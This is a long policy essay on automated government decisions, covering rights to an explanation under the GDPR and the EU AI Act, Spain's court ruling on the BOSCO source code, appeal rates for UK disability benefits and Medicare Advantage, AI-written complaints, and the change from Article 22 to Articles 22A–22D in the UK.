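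The CJEU ruling summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires a company that automates credit assessments to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

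The case involved a private company, but the GDPR also binds public bodies. (New CJEU rulings no longer bind British courts, which may still take them into account.)

The suggestion about different data is useful, but a department could follow it and still mislead people. Suppose that Denise's claim scored 78 and the software flags anything above 70. The mismatch in her earnings added 35 points, and two changes of address in a year added 10. Without the mismatch she would have scored 43, and without the moves, 68. The department could truthfully tell her that her claim would not have been flagged if she had not moved twice. That would not help her, since she did move twice. Only being told about the earnings mismatch would lead her to the duplicate entry. A fair explanation would have to give every factor that could have changed the result on its own, or at least the largest.

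This GDPR right covers decisions that the law regards as automated, so an official's involvement may take a case outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the article covers decisions based on a system's output even when a human takes part. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

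### Whether the Digital Omnibus delayed Article 86

Shortly before the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Two law firms' guides, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explain that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

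Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not move. On a plain reading, the Omnibus therefore did not delay Article 86, and the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

A public body that did not want to explain itself could still argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. It could also rely on the separate rules for systems already in use. SRD Rechtsanwälte write that the high-risk obligations generally apply to such systems only after a significant change in their design, and FPF gives August 2030 as the date by which providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply. If a court decided that those rules also cover Article 86, a department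 that had run the same fraud model since 2024 might not have to explain its results until 2030.

The Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the duty in Article 26 (Chapter III, section 3) to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. Until then, a claimant may have the right to ask for an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to tell her that such a system was used.

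### Spain's ruling on source code

The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans, so the Act probably does not cover BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for Spain's discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes or a no. It gives a reason when it cannot complete the check, but not when it finds an applicant ineligible.

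Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed errors in 2019 that were keeping eligible people from the discount. It told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had demanded that large families give a form of consent the regulations did not require.

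Two courts nevertheless refused access to the source code. They accepted a government report that, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), claimed someone with the code could attack the ministry's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and even reach tax data.

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The government had argued that it owned the copyright in BOSCO. The judges answered that copyright exists largely to reward creators in a market, while the state had written BOSCO itself to carry out a public duty. They added that confidentiality terms could control any remaining risk of misuse.

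The judges accepted that disclosing code can make a program's security weaknesses more dangerous. But that is true of all software, so if it justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public system. They added that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The Tribunal Supremo also held that the ministry's description of what BOSCO did was insufficient. The reasons for an automated decision lie in how programmers turned the regulations into code, and only the code shows whether they did so correctly. The program repeats any mistake in the code for every applicant in the same position.

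This ruling is compatible with the CJEU's holding seven months earlier that an algorithm is not an adequate explanation, because the two cases concerned different needs. The Austrian customer wanted to know why a company had refused her, and she needed a few intelligible sentences. Civio needed the code to check whether BOSCO applied the law correctly to everyone, since an explanation from the ministry would have described only what officials believed the program did. A widow whom BOSCO wrongly refuses could use an explanation to support her own complaint, and an expert could use the code to find out who else is affected.

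Civio found the first errors without the code, which suggests that specifications and test results can reveal a lot. These documents are also easier for a government to release than code. But without the code, nobody outside the ministry could tell whether there were other errors.

Despite the ruling, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, more than seven years after the request, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*. Civio listed enforcing the ruling among its aims for 2026.

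### Public registers and individual notices

A public register should at least let people find out that a system exists without having to sue. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department records who supplied a tool, what data it uses, how officials use the output and what risks the department has identified. Denise's adviser could look up the benefit she claims and learn that the department matches claims against tax records. Journalists and researchers can do the same before anyone has suffered a wrong decision.

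But the register describes tools rather than individual claims, so Denise could learn from it that the department uses a scoring model on some claims, but not whether it used the model on hers, what score she received or which data produced it. She would also have to think of looking, and the letter gave her no reason to. The register also has gaps, so someone who finds no record for her local council cannot conclude that the council has no system.

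Departments also write their own entries. If Arkansas had kept such a register, its officials would have had to describe an algorithm they did not understand. They would probably have copied the vendor's description, and the entry would have looked complete. A register may still help if filling in the form makes an official realise that she does not understand the system. Civio wants Spain to go beyond voluntary openness and create a mandatory national register that makes automated systems traceable and open to audit.

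Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that it was using machine learning to flag benefit payments as potentially fraudulent and stop them before paying them. A parliamentary committee recommended an annual report to Parliament. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, responded that the department should also notify people when it had used an automated tool in a decision about them, and publish plans for redress where a tool had contributed to an unlawful or unfair decision.

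A standard notice in every letter would achieve little by itself, because people ignore most small print. If software ranks 10,000 claims and staff investigate the top 200, the department could put a short general notice on the claim form and send the 200 claimants a specific one with the data and the main reasons. This would not suit every system, because the harm sometimes falls on people the software does not flag. A woman whom VioGén rates at low risk may need to know her score more urgently than one it rates at high risk, and most of the women in the Eticas audit did not know theirs.

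The Public Law Project also wanted the department to publish its equality and data-protection assessments, the data used to train each tool, and a copy of each tool that outsiders could run. Such a copy could be especially useful to advisers. Someone helping Denise could enter her claim with two wage reports, then with one, and compare the results without reading any code. Publishing the training data is harder to defend without strict safeguards, because it contains past claimants' personal records.

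### Explanation without power

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". They argued that people often lack the time, expertise and resources to use an explanation, so a right to an explanation can look like a remedy but provide little redress. A government might prefer explaining decisions to correcting them, since explaining is cheaper.

The Houston case supports the view that an explanation is not enough if people cannot get the decision changed. A teacher who received a full, clear account of her score and found a wrong figure in it would still have faced a district unwilling to rerun the analysis for one person. Unemployed people in Poland's third profile could not appeal, so no explanation would have changed their category. The Arkansas ruling on letters dealt with how the department explained the cuts and left the method of calculating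 care in place.

The lawyers in Arkansas could make their case only because they had found out what the algorithm did. An official can dismiss a complaint about reduced care hours as disappointment, but the fact that an amputee's care was cut because he has no foot problems is evidence that the system is defective, and other people assessed by the same system can use it too. In Houston, teachers could not check their scores, and this became the basis of the claim that led to the settlement. Information can therefore be useful to a lawyer, a court or a campaign group even when the person who first receives it can do nothing with it alone.

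Edwards and Veale's objection is best read as a reason to consider carefully what accompanies an explanation. Denise should receive hers while she can still appeal, and the official who answers her call should be able to correct the record. If that official can only read the explanation aloud, the department has spent money on describing more precisely how it wronged her, but the official still can't fix the error.

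### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Departments also argue that people will use what they learn to cheat. The Home Office gave this reason when it refused to list the decisions for which its IPIC tool makes recommendations. The argument is sometimes right, but its strength depends on what the department would disclose.

It is very weak for eligibility rules. The regulations already state who qualifies for Spain's electricity discount, and if BOSCO applies them correctly, a dishonest applicant learns nothing from the code that she could not learn from the regulations. If BOSCO applies them incorrectly, an applicant might exploit the mistake, but the government ought to correct it anyway. (The Spanish ruling dealt with copyright and hackers, so it does not settle how much a department must reveal about fraud detection.)

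It is also weak when applied to a claimant's own data. Seeing the two wage reports does not help Denise cheat. Telling everyone that the department compares claims with tax records may even deter some fraud, because a claimant cannot easily change what her employer reports.

The argument is much stronger for warning signs that a fraudster can easily change. If a model flags several claims paid into one bank account, a gang that knows this will open more accounts. Individual explanations could gradually reveal the same information. A gang with 50 false claims might collect the reasons for each refusal and work out most of the warning signs.

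A department can limit that risk and still explain its decisions to honest claimants. It can tell Denise which facts counted against her but show the exact weights and thresholds only to a regulator or court, much as the CJEU requires for trade secrets. It can also investigate a random sample of the claims that the model does not flag. If it samples 5% of them, and a gang that has learned to avoid every warning sign submits 50 claims, investigators have about a 92% chance of picking at least one. Random checks also show the department how much fraud its model misses.

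## Why few people appeal

A clear letter helps only those who then object, and most people don't. The most complete British figures are for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical release from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), follows 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025 through internal review and appeal.

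Claimants asked DWP to review 20% of these decisions. DWP changed the award in 16% of the reviews it completed, and claimants appealed after 34% of all completed reviews. DWP conceded 19% of the appeals before the hearing, and tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard. Overall, claimants appealed against 7% of the initial decisions and tribunals overturned 3%.

The 7% is a share of all decisions, including the 54% that awarded the benefit, so disappointed people appeal more often than that. If every appeal had come from someone DWP had refused outright, about 15% of those people would have appealed. The true share is lower, because some people who appealed had an award and wanted a bigger one.

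The pattern is similar in Medicare Advantage, under which the US government pays private insurers to cover older or disabled people. The insurers require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, gives the number of refusals and appeals.

| | PIP, initial decisions 2021–2025 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
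|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 52.8 million |
| Share refused | 46% | 7.7%, in full or in part |
| Share of refusals appealed | at most 15% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 65% of those heard | 80.7%, in full or in part |

The two success rates measure different things. A PIP appeal goes to an independent tribunal, while a Medicare Advantage appeal goes first to the insurer that refused the treatment, so it is closer to an internal review. American insurers reversed their own decisions about five times as often as DWP did. One possible reason is that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but 47% in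 Medicaid managed care, which has no such automatic review.

Neither programme's statistics separate out the decisions that involved software. They show how rarely people appeal against public decisions in general, and the appeal rate for automated decisions could be higher or lower.

### Success on appeal and the error rate

In April to June 2026, 67% of the PIP appeals that reached a hearing succeeded, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a tribunal often hears evidence that the original official never saw, so this figure is not DWP's error rate across all PIP decisions.

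Medicare Advantage is a rare case where the success rate of appeals can be compared with the error rate among refusals. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients and doctors appealed in 2019. Federal inspectors examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued that year. The American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022) reports that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. Using the success rate to estimate the error rate would therefore have overstated it by a factor of about six.

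KFF points out that some successful appeals probably supplied a document missing from the first request. But the HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the US health department's watchdog, found that insurers sometimes asked for more paperwork when the records already on file were sufficient.

The same figures show how many errors appeals miss. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed against 7.5% of refusals, so the reversals came to about 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, some 7 of the 13 wrong refusals in every hundred were left standing. (This is rough, because the appeal figures cover all the insurers and the sample covers only 15.)

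Appeals provide a minimum estimate of how many decisions were wrong. In June 2024, patients and doctors appealed against 18% of refusals to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. At least 17% of all the refusals were therefore overturned. For PIP, internal review, DWP's concessions and the tribunal's rulings together changed roughly 7% of initial decisions. Appeals can't show how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong, because nobody reviewed them.

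### What stops people

The public administration scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divide the burden of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, evidence, travel and waiting involved. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's affairs.

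Automation probably adds most to the learning costs. People have always had to find out that they could appeal, but when a letter leaves out the data and the software's role, they also have to find out that there is something to appeal about. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which a person does because she thinks it is wrong, from "recourse", in which she accepts it as correct and tries to get a better result. A person who mistakes an error for a correct decision may put a lot of work into recourse. Denise Harker, for example, might cut her hours at the school kitchen to bring her earnings below a limit she had never exceeded.

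Most of the effort and delay involved in appealing predates the software. A PIP claimant normally has one month to ask for an internal review and, if it fails, another month to appeal. In April 2026 the typical review of a new claim took 43 days, and benefit appeals that ended that spring had taken an average of 37 weeks. A claimant who goes through both stages can therefore expect to wait about ten months. About 60% of people whose internal review changed nothing did not go on to appeal.

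Automation can make an old appeal deadline harder to meet. Suppose a department runs a new data match overnight and sends 5,000 letters the next day, in a region where advice centres can take 200 new clients a month. An official working through paper files would have taken a year or two to send the same letters. The deadline is still one month, but most of the 5,000 recipients will reach it before an adviser can see them.

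Those centres also have less help to offer than before. In April 2013, the month PIP began, most benefits cases in England and Wales lost legal aid. The cut was unrelated to automation, but it does more harm when the dispute is about software. Without a lawyer, a claimant can describe her bad back to a tribunal more easily than she can explain why a matching program counted her wages twice.

Online services can save effort for people who are comfortable with them. DWP has offered an online application for PIP in some postcodes since July 2023. When there is no other route, a person without a reliable connection may miss a deadline that she could have met by post. Even a confident user may find that the form lets her report a change in her circumstances but not an error in the government's record of her wages.

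Some people don't appeal because they fear losing what they have, a deterrent that long predates computers. A reviewer or tribunal can lower a PIP award, so a claimant with a modest award takes a risk by appealing. The fear doesn't stop everybody. Between 2021 and 2025, DWP reconsidered 2.6 million existing awards and ended about 180,000 of them (7%). Claimants requested 300,000 internal reviews of those decisions, so at least 100,000 of the requests must have come from people who still had an award to lose. It is unknown how many others were deterred from asking.

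The belief that the computer must be right is the deterrent to appealing most closely tied to automation, and there is little direct evidence of how common it is among claimants. The Lords committee heard about the same belief among the people who use the tools. Denise might also have trusted a typed ledger over her own memory, but she could have asked the clerk who kept it.

A front-desk clerk may matter more to people who want to appeal than any explanation of the decision. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with other people, including front-line officials and outside helpers. If this is right, a department that replaces its front desk with an automated letter removes some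 of the help people need to object, however good the letter is.

### Perceived fairness and real appeals

Most experiments on people affected by algorithms measure whether a process seems fair. In one, Yurrita Semperena recruited online participants and varied whether a decision came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to appeal. Explanations and appeal routes made the decision seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight did, which suggests, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), that the mere presence of an overseer may not be enough.

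A later part of Yurrita Semperena's work combined interviews with a large survey experiment and did find that human intervention improved perceptions. The effect depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. The two results are compatible if people care about what the human does and knows, which participants can't learn just from reading that "a human oversees the system".

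How people perceive a right of appeal is weak evidence of whether they will use it. They may like having the right and never exercise it. Having it could even discourage appeals, if claimants who think the process was fair conclude that the result must be right as well. A department that measured only satisfaction could improve its score by adding an appeal option that nobody uses.

There are few studies of real appeals, and one of the more informative is about online platforms. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of users whose posts a platform had removed. Of the respondents, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 hadn't known how to appeal, and others hadn't expected a reply. Even the users who had appealed complained that the platform told them about the option without explaining how to use it.

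Nearly half of these users appealed, a far higher share than in PIP or Medicare Advantage. But people who fill in a survey about deleted posts are probably angrier than average, and objecting to a deletion takes much less work than preparing for a tribunal. The reasons for not appealing seem more likely to apply to government decisions than the percentage does. There is no study in which similar people receive the same wrong decision, some are told that a computer made it and others that an official did, and researchers count who appeals.

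### From 10,000 wrong decisions to 1,320 corrections

Suppose a benefits department makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. To get a decision corrected, the person affected has to suspect an error, ask for an internal review in time and, if the review fails, appeal. The table's rates for the internal review and the appeal are loosely based on PIP, while the rates for suspecting an error and asking for a review are guesses.

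| Step | People who reach it | Decisions corrected | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect that the decision is wrong | 10,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Ask for an internal review in time | 6,000 | – | 3,000 |
| Internal review | 3,000 | 600 | – |
| Appeal after the review fails | 2,400 | – | 1,440 |
| Outcome of the appeal | 960 | 720 | 240 |
| Total | | 1,320 | 8,680 |

The department corrects 13% of its errors, although 75% of appeals succeed. The largest group of people whose errors go uncorrected, 4,000, never suspect a mistake. Another 3,000 suspect one but don't ask for a review. Officials therefore never take a second look at about four-fifths of the uncorrected cases.

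A flawless tribunal would correct only 240 more decisions. If everyone suspected the error and all the other rates stayed the same, corrections would rise from 1,320 to 2,200. If instead everyone who already suspected an error asked for a review, corrections would rise to 2,640. Getting people to act on their suspicions would thus correct more errors than making everyone suspicious, even though more people drop out because they never suspect an error. This ranking depends on the invented rates. The small gain from a perfect tribunal depends less on them, since it follows from how few people get that far.

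### Appeals and complaints written with AI

Language models now make it easier to appeal. Denise could paste her letter into a chatbot and have a polite request for an internal review within a minute. The chatbot would have no information about the duplicate wage report, but it might suggest asking the department for every entry it held about her earnings, which is the most useful request she could make.

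Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* cites an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. The American experience suggests that AI writing tools may particularly help people who are less proficient in English, whose learning and compliance costs are among the highest.

It is much harder to show that AI explains the recent growth in complaints. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* lists six British public ombudsmen whose caseloads grew by 16% to 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Paula Sussex, who heads the office, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that staff could see the use of AI in their casework. Yet the office's *Media FAQ* shows that complaints needing an investigation rose by 15% in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed,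 and by 12% in 2024–25. The office also blames staff shortages and other strains on public services.

Benefit appeals have risen more suddenly. The tribunal received 46,000 in April to June 2026, up 55% from a year earlier, and PIP appeals alone rose by 52%. Chatbots may have contributed, but DWP's statistics suggest that much of the rise came from DWP completing more internal reviews. It completed 42% more reviews of PIP decisions in the quarter to April 2026 than a year before, and every unsuccessful review allows another claimant to appeal. Requests for a review rose by only 10%. If chatbots were the main cause, one would expect these requests to have risen more, because the form is easier than the one for an appeal and nobody has to face a judge.

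The case for an AI effect is stronger in judicial review. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, against 3,647 in the whole of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be 44% higher than the 2025 total. (The paper gives the increase as 36%, which doesn't match its totals.) Most of the growth is in cases outside immigration and crime, such as housing and social security. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who heads the court that hears these cases, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. If he is right, Guy and Tomlinson would find it striking, because judicial review is harder and more expensive to start than an ordinary complaint. But his suspicion hasn't been confirmed, and applications were also high in the mid-2010s.

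Employment tribunals mostly hear disputes with employers, but their judges face the same uncertainty. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the judges warn AI is increasing the number and complexity of submissions. Their evidence for added complexity in EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) is anecdotal.

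More complaints need not mean many more corrected errors. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264, and thinks part of the rise came from AI tools recommending the office. Inquiries rose only 19%, from 415 to 492. Some of the extra complaints were probably outside the office's remit, although a fixed number of staff also limits how many inquiries an office can open.

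AI-written complaints can also be inaccurate. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes a small sample in which up to a third of people's replies to its initial assessments seemed to be largely AI-written. Some were helpful, but others took caseworkers a long time to verify, and the service has seen AI-written submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions. Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23%. It told Capital Brief, for the article *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, that some AI-written complaints relied on legal arguments that don't apply in Australia. Both bodies deal with private firms, but a benefits tribunal would also have to spend time checking invented precedents.

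European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints* reports that the Belgian pensions ombudsman has encountered people who doubt the pension service's answer about their pension because a chatbot gave them a different one. The pension service is nearly always correct. This new form of the belief that the computer must be right leads to unnecessary complaints, whereas in Denise's case the belief would discourage a necessary one.

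Delay affects everyone in the queue, including people who wrote their own appeals. The benefits tribunal closed 31,000 cases in April to June 2026, 15,000 fewer than it received, and had 129,000 open at the end of June. At that pace it would need about a year to clear them even if nobody appealed again. The success rate for PIP appeals was one percentage point higher than the previous year's, but this is weak evidence about the newest appeals because, with an average wait of 37 weeks, most of the cases decided that spring had begun before the surge.

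## The right to a human decision-maker

An appeal comes after a decision, and most people never make one. European data-protection law also applies earlier, limiting which decisions an organisation may leave entirely to software. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing for rulings that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995, which Article 22 of the GDPR replaced in May 2018.

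### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Selecting a claim for investigation is harder to classify because its effects can range from the minor inconvenience of sending another payslip to a suspension of payments that leaves a family unable to pay the rent.

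An organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". Europe's data-protection regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". They also read the article as a prohibition. This matters because few people complain, and under a prohibition an organisation breaks the law by making a banned decision whether or not anyone does.

The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, based on her explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. A government will usually rely on the third, since a claimant has no contract with the benefits office and can hardly refuse consent freely when she needs the money.

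Yet Article 22 guarantees least when a law authorises the automated decision. Under the other two exceptions, a person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't list them. Germany, for example, permits a fully automated administrative decision if legislation provides for it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. (Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face a stricter test throughout the EU: explicit consent or a substantial public interest.) Calling Article 22 a right to a human decision-maker therefore overstates the protection it gives against governments. A parliament can authorise a fully automated decision, and a claimant's right to human intervention then depends largely on the law it passed.

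Regulators do enforce the article. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data-protection regulator, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The drivers complained in 2020, so even a successful complaint can take six years. The case was also easier than many involving governments, because the Dutch regulator found that no human had taken part in the decisions.

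### Scores that someone else acts on

In CJEU case C-634/21, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan.

On that argument, nobody would have owed her much of an explanation, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had supposedly decided nothing. On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

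The same thing can happen between public bodies. Suppose a central fraud unit scores benefit claims, and local offices suspend payments in 97 of every 100 cases above the unit's threshold. Local officials sign the suspensions and can refuse to do so. But if they draw strongly on the score in practice, the unit's calculation may already be a decision under Article 22, and the unit would need a legal exception for it. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

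It is less clear how much the ruling helps when one department both calculates the score and acts on it. The missing explanation that worried the court is a smaller problem in that case, because the department has all the information. A judge might examine just whether the department's official did more than a token review.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the article's ban with a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions. This would have undercut the regulators' reading of the article as a prohibition. The proposal was part of a package on data rules that White describes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That package is a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.

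The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft that appeared to drop the restructuring (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The compromise also clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help a lender but do little for a benefits office. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the planned simplifications of the GDPR, and none concerned Article 22.

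The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Article 22 remains unamended, and neither side seems eager to weaken it much.

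### What became lawful in the UK

Britain weakened the right to a human decision-maker on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR. Previously, an organisation needed one of three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. It may now do so unless a specific restriction applies.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one for decisions that use special category data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The safeguards in Article 22C are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Article 22D lets the responsible minister make regulations, including on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

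The new rules change less for government departments than they appear to, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation, and the old Article 22 permitted automated decisions authorised by law. The rules probably matter more to companies, and to public bodies acting under broad general powers, such as a council that awards hardship grants.

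The type of data can make a large difference to a claimant. An application for a disability benefit contains health information, so a department would need explicit consent, or both legal authority and a substantial public interest, to let software alone refuse it. Denise Harker's benefit depends on her earnings, so software alone could suspend her payments. She could then demand human intervention, but Article 22C does not require the department to keep paying her while she waits.

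The government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation, and that safeguards could protect people without a general ban. A good argument for this view is that a ban rewards a department for adding an employee who approves everything, because the employee makes the decision look human. If the department may automate openly, it has less need for this pretence, and the claimant gets a clear set of rights. But the department still has an incentive to pretend, because it can avoid providing the safeguards if it can point to a human.

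Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, published while the bill was before the House of Commons, sets out the critics' argument that data outside the special categories can also discriminate, because one fact may stand in for another. Durham police's tool for predicting reoffending, since withdrawn, used 34 categories of data, including two types of postcode, and so risked carrying over any past over-policing of poor areas. The argument is a sound objection to treating special category data as the only dangerous kind, but it is weaker as a defence of the old Article 22, which did not protect people from the Durham tool as long as an officer genuinely made the decision.

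The critics also object to the minister's power under Article 22D. A future government that found the safeguards expensive could use regulations to declare that a brief check by an official counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but it approves nearly all such regulations and cannot amend them.

### The official who always agrees

The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the new articles, requires reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They must also weigh the recommendation, consider all the available data and take other relevant factors into account. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

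Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in an earlier case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts. It found no meaningful human input even though employees had taken part. According to Computer Weekly, the drivers had no chance to appeal, and the employees did not necessarily know enough to influence the outcome.

The table shows how the rules would apply to three ways of suspending Denise's payments.

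| How the payments stop | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends them by itself | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful, with the Article 22C safeguards |
| A caseworker clicks "approve" without considering the file | Still solely automated | Still solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| A caseworker considers the file, could refuse, and agrees | Outside Article 22, unless the score itself counts as a decision | Outside the safeguards |

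Denise's caseworker falls between the last two rows. She had the authority to refuse and probably understood the benefit rules, but she did not know about the duplicate-pay fault and had no time to call the employer. The department would say an experienced official reviewed the case, but Denise could answer that nobody can meaningfully review a match without knowing how the matching can go wrong.

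To argue that the decision was solely automated, Denise would need to know what her caseworker saw, how long they spent on the decision and how often they disagreed with the software. Article 22C would entitle her to information about the decision only if it was solely automated, which is what she is trying to establish. She can ask for her own personal data under the ordinary right of access, but she won't necessarily learn from it how her caseworker handles other people's claims.

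The caseworker's override rate also would not show whether Denise's case was reviewed carefully, because a careful official and a careless one can have the same rate. The law treats the two very differently, but both would send Denise the same letter, so she could not tell from it which kind of official had handled her case.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a medical matching tool for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, and says that an agent reviews each case before deciding. Computer Weekly reports that the department's risk assessment accepts that agents' decisions could become less meaningful if they simply follow the tool's suggestions. This does not prove that agents do so, but it does mean that the department cannot treat an agent's presence as sufficient evidence of meaningful involvement, particularly since the tool handles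 health data and a solely automated decision would have to satisfy Article 22B.

### Two Australian assessment tools

When Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme for older people, began in November 2025, a trained assessor interviewed each person and entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then converted the answers into a classification that determined the person's funding. The assessor could not override the result, even after seeing the person struggle with everyday tasks. A person who disagreed had to ask for a review.

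The government defended the design on grounds of consistency, arguing that people with the same needs should receive the same funding, whoever assesses them and wherever they live. This is a serious argument, because if assessors can add money at their discretion, an articulate family may get more than a woman who doesn't like to complain. But the tool can treat two people equally only on the facts that its questions cover. If it has no good question about a husband who can no longer lift his wife, it will give the same classification to couples with very different needs.

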